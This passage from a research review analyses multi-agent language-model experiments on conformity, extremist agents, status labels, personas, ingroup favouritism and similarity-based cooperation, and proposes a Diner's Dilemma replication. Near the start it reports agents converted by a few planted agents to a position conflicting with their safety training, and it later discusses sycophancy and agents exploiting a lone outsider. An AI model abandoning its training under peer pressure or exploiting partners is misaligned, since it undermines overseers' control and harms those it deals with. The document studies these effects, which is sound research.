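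De Marzo and colleagues observed this kind of lasting change in simulations. Their follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy, according to Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026). A small number of agents programmed to support a position that conflicted with the models' safety training could convert the others, which kept the position after the programmed agents had gone. De Marzo told Dolan that the original set-up was deliberately minimal, with no memory, stakes or correct answer.

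Minorities don't always prevail. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents repeatedly described things to each other. When agents were few, they adapted to human conventions. They shifted the group towards their own conventions only when they made up a large share of it. These agents weren't told to hold out, which may be why they were more accommodating.

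In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put agents with fixed extreme views into a simulated population of 104. With five extremists in an election scenario, average opinions moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards theirs on a seven-point scale for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but only 0.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The extremists probably did not cause all of this movement. In a financial-crisis scenario, one extremist moved opinions by 2.80 points on average and ten moved them by 2.83. Chen and colleagues compared these results with a survey taken before the agents had talked, not with a population that talked without extremists. Agents discussing a financial crisis might well become more alarmed without any extremists, which would explain why ten had hardly more effect than one.

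A five-round prisoner's dilemma, the only one of these experiments that measured payoffs, did include a proper comparison with a population without extremists. Adding extremists lowered cooperation across the whole population from 95.4% to 83.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. Some of the fall is automatic, since the extremists always defected. If there were five of them, as in most of the experiments, cooperation among the other GPT-5.5 agents fell from 95.4% to about 87%.

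The average payoff also fell, by more than 30% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a few uncooperative agents can make a population poorer. But this average includes the extremists and doesn't show how much they gained or how much the others lost. All the agents ran on the same model. An agent that stops cooperating after a partner defects may also be protecting itself rather than conforming.

### Whether conformity can explain lost payoffs

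In the Diner's Dilemma, the lone Llama agent would have lost less by copying its partners' expensive orders, so its loss came partly from not conforming.

Llama might instead have conformed to what the others announced. That could explain some of its cheap orders among GPT-5.2 agents, which mostly promised to order cheap. It would not explain Llama's larger loss among Claude agents, which mostly announced "expensive". Llama 3.3 70B, which almost always ordered cheap in the single-round version, also showed little conformity in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, where it almost never followed a wrong majority.

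Conformity reduces an agent's earnings in some games but not in others. In Weakest Link, an agent whose partners make little effort does best to match them, so the lone Claude agent among GPT-5.2 agents would have earned even less by making full effort. In El Farol, five agents that copy each other either overcrowd the bar or leave it empty.

Agents that are alike may make the same choice without influencing each other, so similar choices don't always come from conformity. Anthropic found that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their payoffs. It attributes such failures to the similarity of agents that run on the same model with similar prompts and information.

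Sycophancy might do more harm in bargaining, where an agent that agrees too readily pays a higher price or accepts a lower one. None of these experiments measured this effect, and their accuracy scores can't be used to estimate it, because an agent that gives up a correct answer under pressure might still bargain hard when told to get the best price.

Testing the connection directly would require measuring conformity and payoffs in the same models. The 12 models in Soffer and colleagues' study would be a good starting point because they conform at very different rates. Each could take Llama's place in the proposed test with four scripted diners. If conformity to announcements causes losses, the most conformist models should lose the most when their partners promise "cheap" and the least when they announce "expensive".

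## What changes when roles, personas and prompts change

How an agent treats its partners may depend on how they are described in its prompt, as well as on its model. Experimenters can test the prompt's effect by changing its wording while keeping the models the same. Most of the available experiments use pairs of agents, so no agent is outnumbered, and few measure payoffs.

### Senior experts and junior trainees

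In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), two agents rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each agent then saw its partner's rating and could revise its own. Barkett counted an agent as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating.

In some pairs, both agents ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. In the others, the second agent ran on the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under standard status, the prompts described the first agent as the "senior expert and team leader" and the second as the "junior trainee". Reversed status swapped these descriptions, and equal status gave both agents the same moderate standing. In one condition, the prompts didn't mention status. The table gives deference rates with 95% confidence intervals.

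| Models | Status | Second agent deferred | First agent deferred | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Standard | 59.2% (54.9–63.5) | 24.1% (20.5–28.0) | 35.1 (30.9 to 39.4) |
| Same | Equal | 44.1% (39.8–48.5) | 42.5% (38.2–46.8) | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.0) |
| Different | Standard | 77.6% (73.7–81.0) | 37.1% (33.0–41.4) | 40.5 (36.1 to 44.7) |
| Different | Equal | 77.9% (74.1–81.3) | 75.7% (71.7–79.3) | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.8) |
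| Different | Absent | 75.4% (71.4–78.9) | 75.8% (71.8–79.3) | −0.4 (−2.0 to 1.2) |
| Different | Reversed | 74.1% (70.1–77.7) | 77.1% (73.2–80.6) | −3.0 (−4.6 to −1.6) |

Barkett's method section gives 50 trials per condition and the results about 498. The intervals fit the larger number.

When the weaker model was the senior expert, both agents deferred about three-quarters of the time, as they did when no status was assigned. Barkett concludes that the models have an implicit sense of their relative capability, which status labels can't override. This is doubtful, because the published prompts never name the partner's model and an agent sees only one number from its partner's work. GPT-4.1 nano also deferred much more often to the weaker model than to a copy of itself, although a sense of capability should produce the opposite.

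A simpler explanation is that copies of one model often give the same rating, and an agent can't defer to a partner that already agrees with it. The narrow intervals for the differences support this, because they imply that both agents deferred or neither did in about 97% of trials in the equal, absent and reversed conditions. Most likely, both deferred whenever their ratings differed.

GPT-4.1 nano was the clear exception as the senior expert, deferring less than half as often as its junior partner. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred 74–78% of the time whatever its status. The reversed condition therefore suggests that the two models respond differently to the same label, and isn't good evidence that either one recognised the other. Pairing two GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, one labelled senior and the other junior, would test this directly, but Barkett didn't run that condition.

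Among copies of GPT-4.1 nano, the junior deferred 15 points more often than an agent of equal status, but the junior label may have had no effect of its own. The agents received their status descriptions before their first ratings, so a senior and a junior may have disagreed more often than two agents with identical prompts, and the junior may have deferred more often only for that reason.

Status also mattered much less when the prompt left the agent to infer whose judgment should take precedence. In a pilot, descriptions of education and experience produced a difference of only 6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The differences were large when the prompt stated whose judgment took precedence, so the agents may have been following a direct order. The same may be true of the instruction to resist, which helped stronger agents that spoke last.

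### The same answers with different personas

A persona is a description of who an agent is supposed to be. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) tested personas of different genders and races on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They wrote the agents' first answers into the conversation in advance so that they could change the personas without changing those answers.

In one example, two agents disagreed about the entropy of a black hole. They settled on whichever answer the agent with the woman persona had started with, so swapping the personas turned a correct group answer into a wrong one. Across the science questions, groups were on average 8 points more likely to adopt the answer of the agent with the woman persona than that of the agent with the man persona after five rounds.

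Li and colleagues paired an agent that had a persona with one that had none, to separate two possible causes, trustworthiness and insistence. They measured a persona's trustworthiness by how often the agent without a persona adopted the other's position, and its insistence by how often the agent with the persona refused to adopt the other's. On average, trustworthiness differed by 6.7 points between the most and least trusted personas, and insistence differed by 4.7 points between the most and least insistent.

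Having a persona at all could matter more than which persona it is. When Gemini agents with racial personas discussed science questions, their insistence differed from that of an agent without a persona by 13.7 points on average, but no two personas differed by more than 6.4. An experimenter who gives only the minority agent a persona would therefore mix the effect of having a persona with the effect of that particular persona.

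Agents also conformed more to partners who shared their persona in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest difference was in debates between Gemini agents with racial personas, where conformity averaged 46.0% for matching pairs and 33.7% over all pairs. The exception was Gemini agents with racial personas on science questions, where matching pairs conformed slightly less.

These effects persisted when several agents tried to persuade one. Black personas persuaded a White one more often than the reverse, and for Gemini the gap grew from 10 to 27 points as the number of persuaders increased. The outnumbered agent's chance of resisting persuasion depended on the personas in the group, even though all its agents ran on the same model.

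### Giving points to one's own group

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether a group label alone affects how agents divide points. They put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. An agent split points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. The middle columns treated both recipients about equally, while columns closer to either end gave one more and the other less.

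Agents' choices shifted towards their own group when one recipient belonged to it and the other didn't. The shift appeared in all three versions of the table, which varied how much one recipient lost for each point the other gained. It disappeared when the prompt described the other group as entirely human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm about treating people fairly, though the comparison can't show why the description mattered.

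This is closer to exploitation than the studies of persuasion are, because the agents controlled someone else's points. But they could choose who gained, which a player in the Diner's Dilemma can't do. An expensive order raises every diner's share of the bill, whichever models they run on, so four GPT agents that ordered expensive meals to harm a lone Llama would also harm one another. Favouritism could affect the game only indirectly, for example if the four trusted each other's promises and ignored the Llama's.

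### Telling agents how alike they are

An agent that learns it is facing a copy of itself may have a reason to cooperate. If two identical agents always make the same choice, they will either both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if both cooperate. This argument is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Evidential decision theory supports the argument because it counts a choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, while causal decision theory counts only the choice's effects.

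*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose from 0% to 100%, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

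Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Each rate comes from only ten answers, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between never and always cooperating is unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether a given score favors cooperation depends on how an agent interprets it. With *CoopEval*'s payoffs, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent may read a score of s as the probability that its partner will make the same choice. If it expects the partner to defect otherwise, cooperating yields 2s on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. If it instead expects a partner that doesn't match its choice to make the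 opposite one, defecting yields 3 − 2s on average and the threshold rises to 75%. Most of the models used the first assumption, but Kundu and colleagues found a few examples of the second.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly because they expected to benefit, with little concern for the total payoff. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise.

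Telling agents that they share a model may increase cooperation less than telling them that they reason alike. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation varied with expectations of shared reasoning, not with shared model identity.

### Why similarity would help a group of five but not four

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test of whether a shared strategy is stable. In their version, b is the probability that a partner will switch if the agent does. If b is 0, the test reduces to the usual one for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the stable strategy is the one with the highest payoff when everybody uses it.

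Applied to the Diner's Dilemma, the test gives different answers for single-model and mixed-model groups. Suppose all five diners order the expensive meal. One that switches to cheap gives up 3.80 and gains 1.20 for every partner that switches too. With four similar partners, its expected gain is

4 × 1.20b − 3.80,

which is positive if b exceeds about 0.79. In a group with one outsider, a majority agent has only three copies of itself. Even if all three are certain to follow, it gains 3.60 and gives up 3.80. A group of five identical agents could therefore reason its way to cheap orders, but four of them with an outsider that always orders expensive could not.

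In Public Goods, a token costs its owner 0.70 and returns 0.30 for each partner that also contributes one. An agent with four similar partners breaks even if each of them is about 58 percentage points more likely to contribute when it does. With three similar partners, the figure is about 78 points, so the members of a majority of four could still have reason to contribute.

This affects the baseline used to identify exploitation. If GPT-5.2 agents knew that all five agents in their group ran on the same model, and ordered the cheap option as a result, they would each earn 3.00 instead of 2.00. The 2.37 they earned in a group with one Llama agent would then be 0.63 below the baseline rather than 0.37 above it. They would no longer be profiting from the mixed group, although Llama would be no better off.

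It is far from certain that naming the models would have this effect. The GPT and Claude models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment were among the least responsive to similarity, and the six repeated games used different versions of both. Similarity also produced much less cooperation with more than two players.

### What the six games' prompts rule out

Shi and colleagues' prompts didn't name the models, assign ranks or personas, divide the agents into groups or give similarity scores. The basic text was the same for every model, except for a formatting note for those that couldn't produce structured output directly. Llama therefore can't have lost because its prompt made it the junior agent, or because the other agents were told that they shared a model and Llama used a different one. They could have guessed this from the wording of Llama's messages, but that seems unlikely. When Kundu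 and colleagues had models read each other's reasoning and judge their similarity, the models consistently rated themselves as highly similar. If agents overestimate how alike they are, they will find it hard to notice that one of them is different.

The same tendency allows another explanation. Llama may have assumed, without being prompted to, that the others would reason as it did and therefore order cheap. This would fit the all-Llama groups, where agents ordered cheap after hearing four announcements of "expensive". It would also explain why Llama ordered cheap less often among models that never did so. Kundu and colleagues did not test a Llama model, but Shi and colleagues could look for this assumption in the agents' private plans, which they already have.

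Models given identical prompts may also understand their goal differently. In the rules, each agent's goal was to maximize its "final payout", but in the surrounding instructions it was to maximize its "outcome". A model could take either phrase to mean its payoff this round, its total over all rounds or a good result for the table. Even if two models understand the goal the same way, one may put it ahead of its habit of cooperating while the other doesn't. The same instruction can affect models differently, as when Barkett's senior label changed one model's behaviour but not the other's.

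### Selfish and group-minded instructions

In Huynh and colleagues' climate-style fund, stressing an agent's own final payoff reduced pointless payments, which suggests that the wording of a goal matters. No published experiment appears to have compared selfish with group-minded instructions in a mixed-model group while measuring each model's payoff.

The goal an agent is given could have a large effect on its choices in the Diner's Dilemma. Switching from the expensive meal to the cheap one lowers a diner's own payoff by 3.80 but saves the other four diners a total of 4.80. An agent told to maximize the group's total payoff should therefore always order the cheap meal, and one told to maximize its own payoff should always order the expensive one.

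If one agent follows the first instruction and four follow the second, the lone agent finishes 5 behind each of the others. This gap is nearly twice the largest that Shi and colleagues measured for a lone Llama, and it could occur even if all five agents run on the same model. A company that tells its purchasing agent to consider everybody's costs could therefore lose money to companies that prompt their agents to act more selfishly, even if it uses the best model available.

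### Prompt variations for a replication

A replication should begin with the Diner's Dilemma, change one part of the prompt at a time, and compare each result with that of the original prompt.

| Change to the original prompt | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Remove the goal | Does Llama order cheap because it gives the goal little weight? |
| State that only the agent's own total over all rounds counts | Does a clearer selfish goal stop the cheap orders? |
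| Make the group's total payoff the goal | Do GPT and Claude agents stop ordering expensive? |
| Name every agent's model correctly | Does knowing the models change how agents treat a lone outsider? |
| Swap the model names | Do agents respond to the stated model or to actual play? |
| Call the lone agent junior and the others senior | Does stated rank change what agents order? |
| Divide the agents into two named teams, with the lone agent in its own | Does a group label matter when it gives no information about the models? |

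If the models are always named correctly, the effect of a partner's name can't be separated from the effect of its behaviour, because both change whenever the experimenter changes the model. Swapping the names would help separate them. For example, four agents might believe that they are facing a Claude agent while actually playing with Llama. If they treated it as they treat a correctly named Claude agent, the name would be responsible. If the payoffs stayed the same as with correct names, the models' play would be the more likely cause.

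Each version should also be tested in single-model groups, because a prompt that changes how agents play with others of the same model changes the baseline. Testing Llama against GPT and Claude in both majority and minority roles, along with the three single-model groups, takes seven conditions per prompt. The eight prompts, including the original wording, would need 56 conditions. At 20 trials each and the original study's average cost per condition, these would cost about $750.

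Where a change affected payoffs, a second round of tests should give the new wording only to the lone agent and then only to the majority. Suppose Llama earns more when every agent is told which models are playing. If it earns just as much when only Llama is told, the improvement comes from its own orders. If its payoff rises only when the others are told, they must be treating it differently. Testing changes to the goal this way would also be useful, because if Llama's partners kept ordering as before, telling only Llama to be selfish could recover at most what it lost through its own cheap orders.
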